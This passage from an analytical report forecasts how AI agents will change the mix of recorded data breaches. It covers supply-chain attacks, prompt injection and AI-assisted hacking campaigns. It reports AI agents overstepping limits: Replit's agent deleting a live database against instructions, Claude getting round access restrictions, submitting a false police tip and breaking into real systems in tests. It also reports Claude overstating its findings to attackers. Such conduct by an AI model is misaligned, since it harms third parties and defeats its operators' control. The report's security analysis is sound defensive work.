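An attack in March 2026 hit a much more widely used package, LiteLLM, which lets one program use AI models from many suppliers, so developers build it into agents and agent frameworks. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanning tool that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Trivy had been compromised in an earlier attack, and LiteLLM believes that intruders used credentials stolen that way to publish two tampered versions of its package on PyPI on 24 March. The malicious code searched the computer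 it ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered malware in a release of LiteLLM. An MCP plugin in Cursor, an AI coding tool, depended on LiteLLM and fetched the newest release without anyone at the company choosing it. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer noticed and used another AI agent, Claude Code, to help find the cause. FutureSearch lost no user data. Without the bug, the theft might well have gone unnoticed for much longer.

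Accounts of the attack's size differ. LiteLLM says the tampered versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, while Kodathala repeats a second-hand figure of about 47,000 downloads in three hours. LiteLLM's own account is the better guide to the duration. At the same download rate, 40 minutes would give only about 10,000 downloads, many of which would be repeat fetches by automated systems. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it specified exactly which releases to use.

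One company, the AI recruiting firm Mercor, has confirmed a security incident linked to the attack. It told The Record that it had moved quickly to contain the incident and was investigating with outside experts. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed on its website to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and Fortune (2026) later reported a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ also published samples, but Mercor had not confirmed the claims when The Record reported them. Hacking groups often exaggerate their thefts, so the amount stolen remains unclear.

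An analyst who knew the whole story would classify the LiteLLM thefts as malware with third-party involvement, as Verizon already does with the back door in SolarWinds' updates. These cases fit none of the four first steps that the DBIR publishes, so they would fall into the one-third of breaches that its chart leaves out. An analyst who knew only that someone had logged in with a valid cloud key would record credential abuse. Mercor's breach could plausibly be recorded either way, as could others that began with a key stolen on 24 March.

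The OECD lists the LiteLLM attack in its monitor of AI incidents, in an AI-written entry titled *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). As with Drift, though, the intruders didn't manipulate any model, and the malware would have run the same way in a program with no AI in it.

### Harm with no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database although he had told it to make no changes. Nobody outside received the data, and Lemkin restored it. The breach mix would therefore not include this incident.

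Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides more systematic evidence about the company's own models. It groups Claude's unintended actions on real websites and servers into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

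The case that drew most attention began in July 2026, when Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the Philadelphia police, who first learned of it when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage of the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

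The false tip made the police's records less accurate, though only in a spam folder, and exposed nobody's data. The restricted data is harder to classify. It is arguably a breach if an agent reaches information that its owner releases only to people with a token, but it is doubtful that anyone would report it as one. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A deployed agent with the same habit could cross limits inside its own company, for example by using a colleague's broader account when its own is denied access. In Anthropic's cases, though, the affected organisations were not the ones running the agent. To them, it would look much like an intruder, and their analysts would probably record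 hacking by an external actor, even though nobody had intended an attack.

More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs of a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched internet access on. That rate is weak evidence about office agents, because the institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network with its usual safeguards against hacking switched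 off.

The search for those four occasions suggests that such events can easily go unrecorded. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which emerged only in August from transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. Few companies keep a full record of what their agents do, and fewer could search one that large.

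### How analysts would file these breaches

Because VERIS has no actor type for an AI agent, an analyst has to classify one as an outsider, an insider or a business partner. An agent that a supplier runs on a customer's behalf could reasonably count as any of these, depending on who was directing it. The table gives the most likely choices.

| Route | Past technology it resembles | Likely VERIS category | Would it show up as an agent breach? |
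|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Cloud servers tricked into fetching data for an outsider, as at Capital One | Hacking, usually as an exploited flaw; possibly phishing | Only if investigators recover what the agent read |
| Stolen agent keys | OAuth tokens for online business software | Hacking, as credential abuse | No |
| Agent persuaded to use its access for the wrong person | Calls to a help desk | Hacking, or misuse if the person is an insider | Only if logs of the conversation survive |
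| Tampered tools and packages | Malicious phone apps; back doors in software updates | Malware, with third-party involvement | Only if someone notes that the package was made for agents |
| Harm with no attacker | Cloud storage left open | Error, or hacking if the agent belonged to someone else | Only in the written notes on the case |

No row produces a clear "yes". Agents could contribute to a noticeable share of breaches while every published category continued to look familiar.

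Verizon could fairly easily add an "AI agent" entry to the VERIS list of actors or assets. Version 1.3.2 mainly added or altered entries in the existing lists, and the VERIS schema for the public community database has since reached 1.3.6. The plans for versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the VERIS project page do not mention AI agents. If Verizon did add an entry, contributors would have to start using it, and old cases would stay as they were.

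The entry would also be useful only if investigators had the evidence to fill it in. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts and found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. It recommends recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, how much freedom it had, and which other agents it gave work to. The last two matter because an agent assembles its tools and sources as it works, so the conditions behind an incident may never have occurred in testing.

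European law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify that the logs must include tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually. The DBIR excludes breaches whose action category is unknown, so a theft through a poorly logged agent could be missing from the dataset even if the victim discovered and reported it.

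### How often planted instructions work

The share of breaches that begin with planted instructions depends partly on how often agents follow them. Kodathala tested 15 AI models in 2026 on eight attack scenarios adapted from the Agents of Chaos cases. Among the models that completed the test, the most resistant refused every attack and the least resistant refused 38%. The most expensive model refused half, so a higher price did not guarantee greater resistance.

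These figures are rough, and the wide differences between models are more believable than any single score. A score of 38% on eight scenarios means three refusals, and one more would have raised it to 50%. The top score is also imprecise, because a model that refuses 69% of such attacks in the long run would still refuse all eight about 5% of the time (0.69^8), if the attacks are independent. Many of the scenarios involve people impersonating an agent's owner, so the results cover more than hidden text in documents. Kodathala also designed a product to stop these attacks, and so had some reason to pick scenarios in which models do badly.

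The AI Risk Quadrant study rated 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do, and how strong their defences were. It found that 11% combined high exposure with strong defences. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reported this in June 2026 under the headline that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document, and the figure has been widely quoted. The study did not test the other 89 agents with a hostile document, so the figure is not a success rate, and an agent with little exposure could fall outside the 11% without being unsafe. The study's more useful finding is that coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the widest exposure, the greatest potential for damage and the weakest defences.

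Even a high refusal rate gives less protection than it suggests, because an attacker can try repeatedly. The formula from the phishing example applies here too. If an agent refuses 99% of planted instructions and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

These numbers are illustrative. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that refuses one message will usually refuse a near copy of it. But attackers can vary the wording, and they can use an AI model to write the variations. What an attacker gains from one success depends on the agent's permissions.

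### Are these risks inherited or new?

Security specialists disagree about whether agents introduce a new kind of risk. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, an agent is one more account with too many permissions, and organisations already know the remedies: giving each account only the permissions it needs, replacing keys regularly, and checking who is making each request.

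Much of the evidence fits. The intruders in the Drift thefts used stolen tokens, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM were tampered software, and Kodathala attributes most of the Agents of Chaos cases to failures of identity or authorisation. Kodathala also tested a traditional remedy, a gateway on a separate machine that checks who sent the latest instruction and whether that person may do what the agent is about to do. The agent can't read or change the gateway's rules. With the gateway in place, none of the attacks on the 15 models succeeded, although the models were just as easy to fool as before. In separate tests, however, an agent that kept its own built-in tools used those and never consulted the gateway.

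Reddy and Gujral argue that prompt injection is a new kind of risk by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input could never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data are both ordinary language. A supplier can fix a particular leak, as Microsoft did, but the model will still read instructions and data together in the next stranger's email. Companies could stop agents from reading outside material, but that would remove much of their usefulness.

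EchoLeak supports both sides. The attack was new in how it slipped instructions past Microsoft's filter, but it got the data out through familiar weaknesses in web software: a link filter that missed one format, images that load automatically, and a trusted service that would fetch any address. Microsoft could fix these weaknesses by conventional means.

The gateway shows where the two positions differ. It works best when the attacker is someone other than the user, such as a stranger in a shared chat who claims to be the boss. Kodathala acknowledges that it does not by itself stop planted instructions that take effect while the agent is working for its rightful user. EchoLeak used such instructions. The employee was entitled to ask the question and Copilot was entitled to read the files, so only a rule about where data may go could have stopped the leak, and the data left through a service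 Microsoft had approved.

So far, the inherited weaknesses account for the thefts. The outsiders who took data, in the Drift and postmark-mcp cases, didn't need to fool a model. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise find much research on attacks against AI systems but few documented incidents, because attackers prefer phishing, stolen logins and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable. That preference could change if those routes became harder or if agents gained access to much more valuable data. The shortage of documented incidents also partly reflects what investigators can see, since a stolen key leaves a login record and a planted instruction may leave only an email that looks harmless.

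Over the next two or three years, most breaches through deployed agents should therefore appear as credential abuse, malware or supplier failures. A forecast should give breaches caused by planted instructions a smaller share, with a wide range that does not narrow merely because suppliers have fixed the published examples.

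## Breaches by attackers who use agents

Attackers who use agents mostly get in by the same routes as other attackers. But agents do the work for less money, and some routes depend on expensive work much more than others.

### Which routes get cheaper

An attacker who wants to make money will go after a group of targets if

p × V > F ÷ N + c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth, F is the one-off cost of preparing the attack, N is the number of targets it can be used on, and c is the cost of each attempt.

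For software flaws, F is large, because someone with rare skills has to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 organisations run a product, preparing the attack costs $60,000, each attempt costs $20, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and a success brings in $4,000. The expected gain per target is $200 and the cost is $320, so the attack loses money. If an agent cuts the preparation cost to $6,000, the cost per target falls to $50 and the attack becomes profitable. If 20,000 organisations ran the product, the attack would have been profitable even without agents. Agents should therefore matter most for flaws in less common products, which attackers used to ignore.

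Phishing is different because preparing a message has always taken little effort. The limit on the attacker is p, the chance that somebody falls for it. Agents will increase phishing's share of breaches only if they write more convincing messages or let criminals work in languages they don't speak.

Attackers could also test stolen passwords easily before agents, since a simple script can try millions. But a script can't work out how an account could be used once it gets in, whereas an agent could do the reading needed for business email compromise across thousands of mailboxes. This would make stolen passwords more valuable, but much of the effect would come after initial access, so figures on initial access wouldn't measure it.

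### What malicious users asked for

The most detailed evidence on how attackers use AI comes from Anthropic's records of 793 malicious users from March 2025 to February 2026, which it shared with Verizon. Anthropic sorted their requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median user asked about roughly 15 techniques, but a few asked about 40 or 50.

Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these people, so at most seven, as high or critical risk. Its ratings take account of technical sophistication and how often its detection systems flagged the user.

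To find out whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things, Verizon's analysts looked at each technique attackers used AI for and counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median count across 9,897 observations was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So attackers were mostly asking AI to do jobs for which dozens of tools already existed.

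The study provides little evidence about the best attackers. ATT&CK lists only documented techniques, so a completely new one could not have appeared in the count. The records also come from one company and include only people it caught, so they would not include a skilled group running an open model on its own computers. These gaps matter less for forecasting the breach mix, because ordinary criminal groups cause most recorded breaches and state-affiliated attackers only about 15%.

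Of 837 observations of attackers seeking AI help to get into systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. If requests for help translated directly into breaches, phishing should have gained the most, but its share of first steps in breaches stayed at about 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it may be helping with fraud against individuals, which the DBIR does not cover.

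That is a reasonable guess, but the flat share doesn't establish it. The number of phishing breaches in the sample roughly doubled, as did the total. AI could have helped phishing considerably without changing its share if other routes grew just as fast.

### Did AI cause the rise in exploited flaws?

Exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% of first steps in breaches just as attackers were starting to use AI to write exploits. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) interprets Verizon's researchers as blaming slow patching more than AI. It also quotes Matthew Hartman, chief strategy officer at Merlin Group, who said Verizon's report confirmed that AI had cut the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from months to hours.

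The dates support the magazine's reading. The breaches in the 2026 edition happened before November 2025, and the AI models that alarmed experts on software flaws were released in about April 2026. But weaker models were already in use, and Anthropic's records overlap with eight of the twelve months the edition covers. About 270 of the observations in those records concerned exploiting flaws. The rise from 20% to 31% represents about 2,200 extra breaches, so to account for them, each of the 270 would have had to lead to about eight breaches on average. This is possible, because one exploit can hit hundreds of victims, but many of the requests for help must have led to no breach, and some came after the DBIR's period had ended.

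The patching figures for flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue offer a better explanation.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws to fix at the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Share not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Detected cases still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

Organisations seem to have patched about as many flaws as before, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to about four. This is only a rough check, because it mixes a median with an overall share. But the number of flaws left wholly or partly open at a typical organisation rose from about seven to about 12. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of more than a billion scanning records, in which detected cases rose from about 296 million to 527 million in a year while the number of organisations stayed about the same. Verizon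 concludes that organisations have a limited capacity to patch and that the volume overwhelmed it.

AI could still be responsible for some of the volume if attackers used it to exploit more flaws, which would then have been added to the catalogue. The age of the flaws suggests that this was not the main cause. Of the 991 KEV flaws with recent activity, attackers were exploiting nearly half almost every day. About 80% of those dated from before 2024, so attackers didn't need an AI model to discover them.

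AI therefore probably accounts for little of the 11-point rise. Heavier patching loads explain part of it, and Verizon's new data sources may explain much of the rest. So forecasters can use 31% as a baseline from before agents had much effect.

Verizon also found that, over six years, the longer attackers had left a flaw alone, the less likely they were to return to it. After about a year without attacks, a flaw was about as likely to be attacked as one that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon's analysts think this is because attackers can build and run only so many exploits at once, and they point out that AI could remove that limit. Old flaws that many organisations never fixed would then become worth attacking again.

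### Attacks that agents mostly ran themselves

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run most of a spying campaign, which Anthropic had detected that September. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got Claude to cooperate by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results.

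Verizon calls the case "a watershed moment" for understanding what the technology can do, but the campaign had almost no direct effect on the mix of breaches. It fell within the period covered by the 2026 edition, and even if all 30 targets had lost data and been included in the dataset, they would have made up about 0.1% of breaches. An analyst would have recorded them as ordinary espionage that began with an exploited flaw or a stolen password.

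*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described a second case in September 2026. The Spanish data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, discovered a flaw and reached personal data. It is fairly clear that someone notified the agency of a breach and blamed an agent, and that the agency took this seriously enough to investigate. How much the agent did without human direction is still a matter of allegation.

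If the login came first, as the description suggests, this breach would count as credential abuse rather than an exploited flaw, even though the agent found a flaw. It is the first such breach reported to this agency, but there may have been earlier ones, since victims can rarely tell whether an intruder used an agent.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much larger claims followed in the autumn. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agent frameworks, programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security testers originally used these programs to check their clients' defences, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally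 resold access to commercial models.

The most prominent framework is Artex, which is free to download. The rise that the NCSC describes began about two months after Artex's release in July 2026. Cloud infrastructure took three or four years to affect the breach mix, but much of that was the time companies took to move their data. Attackers can adopt agents without waiting for their victims to change anything.

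The FBI warned in November that some intrusions using the AI tool Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). An attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave and medical reimbursement systems for more than ten days. Politico reported that the EU's security team had identified the tool as Artex. A Commission spokesman called the attack "AI-generated" but did not name the tool. He said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, although the Commission had notified some affected people. The case may therefore count as a small breach, or only as an incident.

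According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses in these cases, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. This agrees with the Anthropic records, and is what we would expect if agents mainly make existing methods of attack easier.

The NCSC gave no number for the rise, and a forecaster should be careful with it. The agency says agents are noisy and easy to detect, so victims are more likely to notice and report them than a patient human intruder. Some attackers have also presumably switched to agents for break-ins they would have carried out anyway. When the NCSC launched its annual review, three weeks before its warning, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. More attacks that use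 AI could therefore mean only a modest increase in attacks overall.

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives figures from Japan's data protection regulator, which receives reports of unauthorised access from most businesses, but not from financial or telecoms firms.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 (12 months) | 1,256 | 3 |
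| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's and about 15 times the previous year's average. A better-informed public or a few nervous companies could not plausibly explain so large an increase on their own, so at least part of it must reflect a real change.

It is harder to say whether agents caused the rise. *Double Trouble* (2026), published by the news site Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's totals don't separate those attacks from others. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreign criminals who could not write the language. The loss of that barrier would explain a rise in phishing. Xinhua, however, lists companies such as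 Sony Life and Bandai Namco that reported unauthorised access to their websites or other systems. The language barrier explains these cases less well, because an attacker needs little Japanese to exploit a flaw in a website.

Breaches at suppliers may also explain the size of the count. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Nippon.com, 6 December 2026) reports a rise in breaches of this kind. If an intruder breaks into one supplier and each of its customers has to notify the regulator, a single attack can produce hundreds of reports. The Drift and MOVEit campaigns worked this way, and agents need not have played any part in them. Without a count of separate attacks, the Japanese figures are better evidence of a surge in victims than in attacks.

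### PHP2Shell

The Japanese reports stop on 16 October, before the main event of the rest of the month. On 21 October the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Together, the flaws, which security researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

AI had an unusually clear role in this case. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and they stayed unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working exploits and reported them to the foundation. In the formula above, AI had reduced F for an attack that had previously looked impossible. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026)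 describes the result as a consequence of old technological debt.

Attackers were quick to try. The first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began shortly after the release, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had worked so far, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. (The BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.)

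Four days later there was still no sign of mass break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that decoy servers run by a Dutch laboratory had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, but only 171 of those addresses sent attack code. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, which he had configured to be easy to break into. Counts of attempts, like counts of malicious phone apps in 2013, did not measure actual breaches.

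Confirmed victims came soon afterwards. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack that the Israeli security company Dream attributed to a suspected China-linked group. The attackers started with about 19,000 exposed firewalls from one manufacturer, got version details from about 5,000, and selected 240 suitable targets in four countries. They took control of 25, including three that belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, and extracted login details from that network.

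Dream found an AI coding tool installed on the attackers' own systems, along with keys for an AI-powered hacking platform. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that a model had helped to write them. Most of this evidence came from what the attackers left behind, and investigators might never have found it from the victims' records alone. The attackers had also built a custom exploit for one manufacturer's equipment, the kind of specialised work that agents should make more common. But a state-backed group trying to get into a government network might well have paid for this work even without agents.

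Another PHP2Shell case turned out to be a mistake. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said on 23 October that attackers had used the flaws to break into a European government agency, but withdrew the claim two days later. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), Unit 42 had seen an attack on a vulnerable PHP application and assumed that these flaws were the way in. The signs of an agent did not depend on that assumption. The intruder had arranged the output of its commands under headings that a program could easily read.

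Breach datasets can contain the same error. When one flaw gets heavy news coverage, investigators who find an unpatched server may record that flaw as the way in, even though the intruder logged in with a stolen password. The 2027 DBIR covers the last ten days of October 2026, when investigators would have been most likely to make this mistake.

In November another PHP flaw reopened the same line of attack, as Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. In December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or the industry had overreacted. The known results can't settle this, because they would look much the same whether quick patching prevented a disaster or a disaster was never likely. Few break-ins were confirmed, and the 25 servers in Dream's case would add very little to the roughly 6,200 breaches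 in the 2026 edition that began with an exploited flaw.

### Defenders with the same tools

PHP2Shell is also the best example of AI helping defenders, since the researchers who built the exploits reported them before releasing any details. AI is helping defenders across the software industry too. According to Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, large technology suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

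A fix does nothing until somebody installs it, however, and it also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports the NCSC's concern that organisations will face a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years. Organisations were already struggling to patch in 2025. In each of the four years Verizon examined, between 60% and 70% of known exploited flaws were still open a week after detection, despite the money and effort spent on faster patching. If organisations cannot patch much faster than this, finding more flaws will help attackers in the short run, even when defenders find them first.

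Organisations patch far more slowly than they now need to. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC also advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to patch within hours, but in 2025 the median time to fix a KEV flaw completely was 43 days.

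Companies that make AI models can ban attackers, as Anthropic did with the 793 users. Bans probably stop the least capable attackers, but Artex and similar tools can run on open models that nobody can switch off. Detection looks more promising because today's agents are noisy. The NCSC expects this advantage to shrink if developers start designing frameworks for stealth.

Defensive agents could eventually change the balance between attackers and defenders. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan in which some agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses while others detected and contained attacks as they happened. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has said that such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on, and that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

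The larger benefit may come from fixing flaws before software is released, so that they never need patching. Verizon found that even companies with well-run development processes typically take six or seven months to correct half of the flaws in the most common categories. Agents could shorten that a great deal, but organisations will keep running the software they already have for years. The 2028 DBIR will cover breaches up to October 2027, which is probably too soon for software with fewer flaws to offset much of what attackers gain from exploits being easier to develop.

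## Calculating a future breach mix

A route's share of breaches depends on the number of breaches through every other route, so it is hard to forecast directly. It is easier to forecast the number of breaches through each route and then calculate the shares.

### The formula

For each route:

recorded breaches = organisations exposed × attempts per organisation × success rate × chance of detection and correct labelling

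share = recorded breaches through the route ÷ recorded breaches through all routes

The exposed organisations are those an attacker could reach by that route. For a firewall flaw, they are the organisations that run the firewall and haven't patched it. For planted instructions, they are the ones whose agents read outside material. Attempts are counted per year, and the success rate is the proportion of attempts in which someone unauthorised obtains data. The last term is the capture rate from the section on datasets, with the added condition that analysts record the breach under the right route. The calculation therefore omits breaches that nobody notices and counts mislabelled ones under another route.

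Published risk models use similar terms. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method of expressing cyber risk in money, combines how often attackers act against an organisation with the chance that they cause a loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. The first two terms give the total number of attempts, which also equals the number of organisations times the attempts on each. The breach mix leaves out damage because it counts every breach equally.

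Nobody publishes reliable values for these terms. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, attribute this to a shortage of good data on each type of attack. For an existing route, a forecaster only needs to estimate how the terms will change, because the current breach count already reflects their present values. If attempts rise by half, the success rate falls by a fifth and the other terms stay the same, the count rises by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

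This doesn't work for a new route, since any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues faced the same problem with types of attack that don't yet happen. Breaches through deployed agents are almost as new, so a forecaster has to estimate each term directly. Suppose 10,000 organisations have a total of 100 recorded breaches a year, and 3,000 of them run agents that outsiders can reach. Attackers make 20 attempts a year on each of the 3,000, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and half of the resulting breaches are recorded as agent breaches. That gives three recorded agent breaches a year.

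If all four terms were twice as large, the answer would be 48. A forecaster who estimated every term at half its true value could therefore forecast a share of 3% when the true share was 32%.

Measuring several terms together removes some guesswork. Peters and Eian followed 110,924 machines at 23 organisations for 12 weeks and found a security incident in 0.134% of their weekly machine records. A company could keep the same kind of record for its agents. If agents had incidents at the same rate, the company would need to run about 430 of them for a year to see 30 incidents, so only large companies could produce a useful figure on their own.

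### A worked case

This example starts with the breaches in the 2026 DBIR that did not come from error or insider misuse. The changes are illustrative. Suppose that attackers with agents double the number of breaches through exploited flaws, credential abuse grows by a fifth, attackers get in through deployed agents in three breaches for every 100 that happen today, and nothing else changes.

| Route | Breaches today | Breaches later | Share later |
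|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 31 | 62 | 45% |
| Phishing | 16 | 16 | 12% |
| Credential abuse | 13 | 15.6 | 11% |
| Pretexting | 6 | 6 | 4% |
| All else | 34 | 34 | 25% |
| Deployed agents | 0 | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 100 | 136.6 | 100% |

Phishing's share falls from 16% to 12% even though the number of phishing breaches stays the same. Phishing breaches would have to grow by about 44% to keep a 16% share. Credential abuse also loses share despite growing. A security team that cut its phishing training because of the lower percentage would still face as many phishing breaches as before.

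Now suppose that analysts recognise only one agent breach in three. The published share for agents is then 0.7%, and the other two-thirds of agent breaches are counted in other categories. If those are all recorded as credential abuse, its share becomes 12.9%, almost exactly today's figure. Readers of the published shares would conclude that credential abuse had held steady and that agents hardly mattered.

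The choice of dataset matters just as much. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers got in through valid accounts without multifactor authentication in 43.9% of the incidents its responders handled in 2025, and through exploited flaws in 24.6%. The Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) also ranks valid accounts first, at 43% to 60% of incidents. Applying the worked case's changes to Rapid7's figures gives 39% for valid accounts and 36% for exploited flaws. So the same assumptions about agents put exploited flaws far ahead with Verizon's data but slightly behind with Rapid7's.

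### Running it backwards

The calculation can also test a forecast that somebody else has made. Gartner (2026) predicts that 25% of breaches will come through agents by 2028. The number of agent breaches needed for a given share is

agent breaches = all other breaches × share ÷ (1 − share)

For agents to account for 25% of breaches, they would have to add about 33 for every 100 today if nothing else grew. In the worked case, where other routes produce 133.6, they would have to add about 45. The number would be lower if attackers switched to agents from other routes. If every agent breach replaced an existing one and the total stayed at 100, 25 would be enough.

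In a dataset the size of the 2026 DBIR's, 33 per 100 is about 6,600 breaches, which is more than the number that began with exploited flaws, currently the largest route. The 33 is also 11 times the three breaches in the earlier illustration. That increase could come from twice as many exposed organisations, two and a half times as many attempts and slightly more than twice the success rate. None of these changes is absurd, but all three would have to happen within a year or two.

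Poor labelling would make the forecast hard to check. If analysts recognised only one agent breach in three, a published share of 25% would mean that agents were involved in 75% of breaches. At the same recognition rate, Gartner's forecast for 2028 could be right even if the published share were only about 8%.

### How fast breaches have grown

A forecaster needs an estimate of normal growth before attributing any growth to agents. The Cyentia Institute found that an organisation's yearly chance of a cyber incident has almost quadrupled since 2008, a rise of about 9% a year. Publicly known incidents grew by 650% in 15 years, or about 14% a year. The total in the worked case rises by 37% over two years, or 17% a year, which is only slightly faster than the growth in publicly known incidents. The worked case is unusual because nearly all the growth comes from one route.

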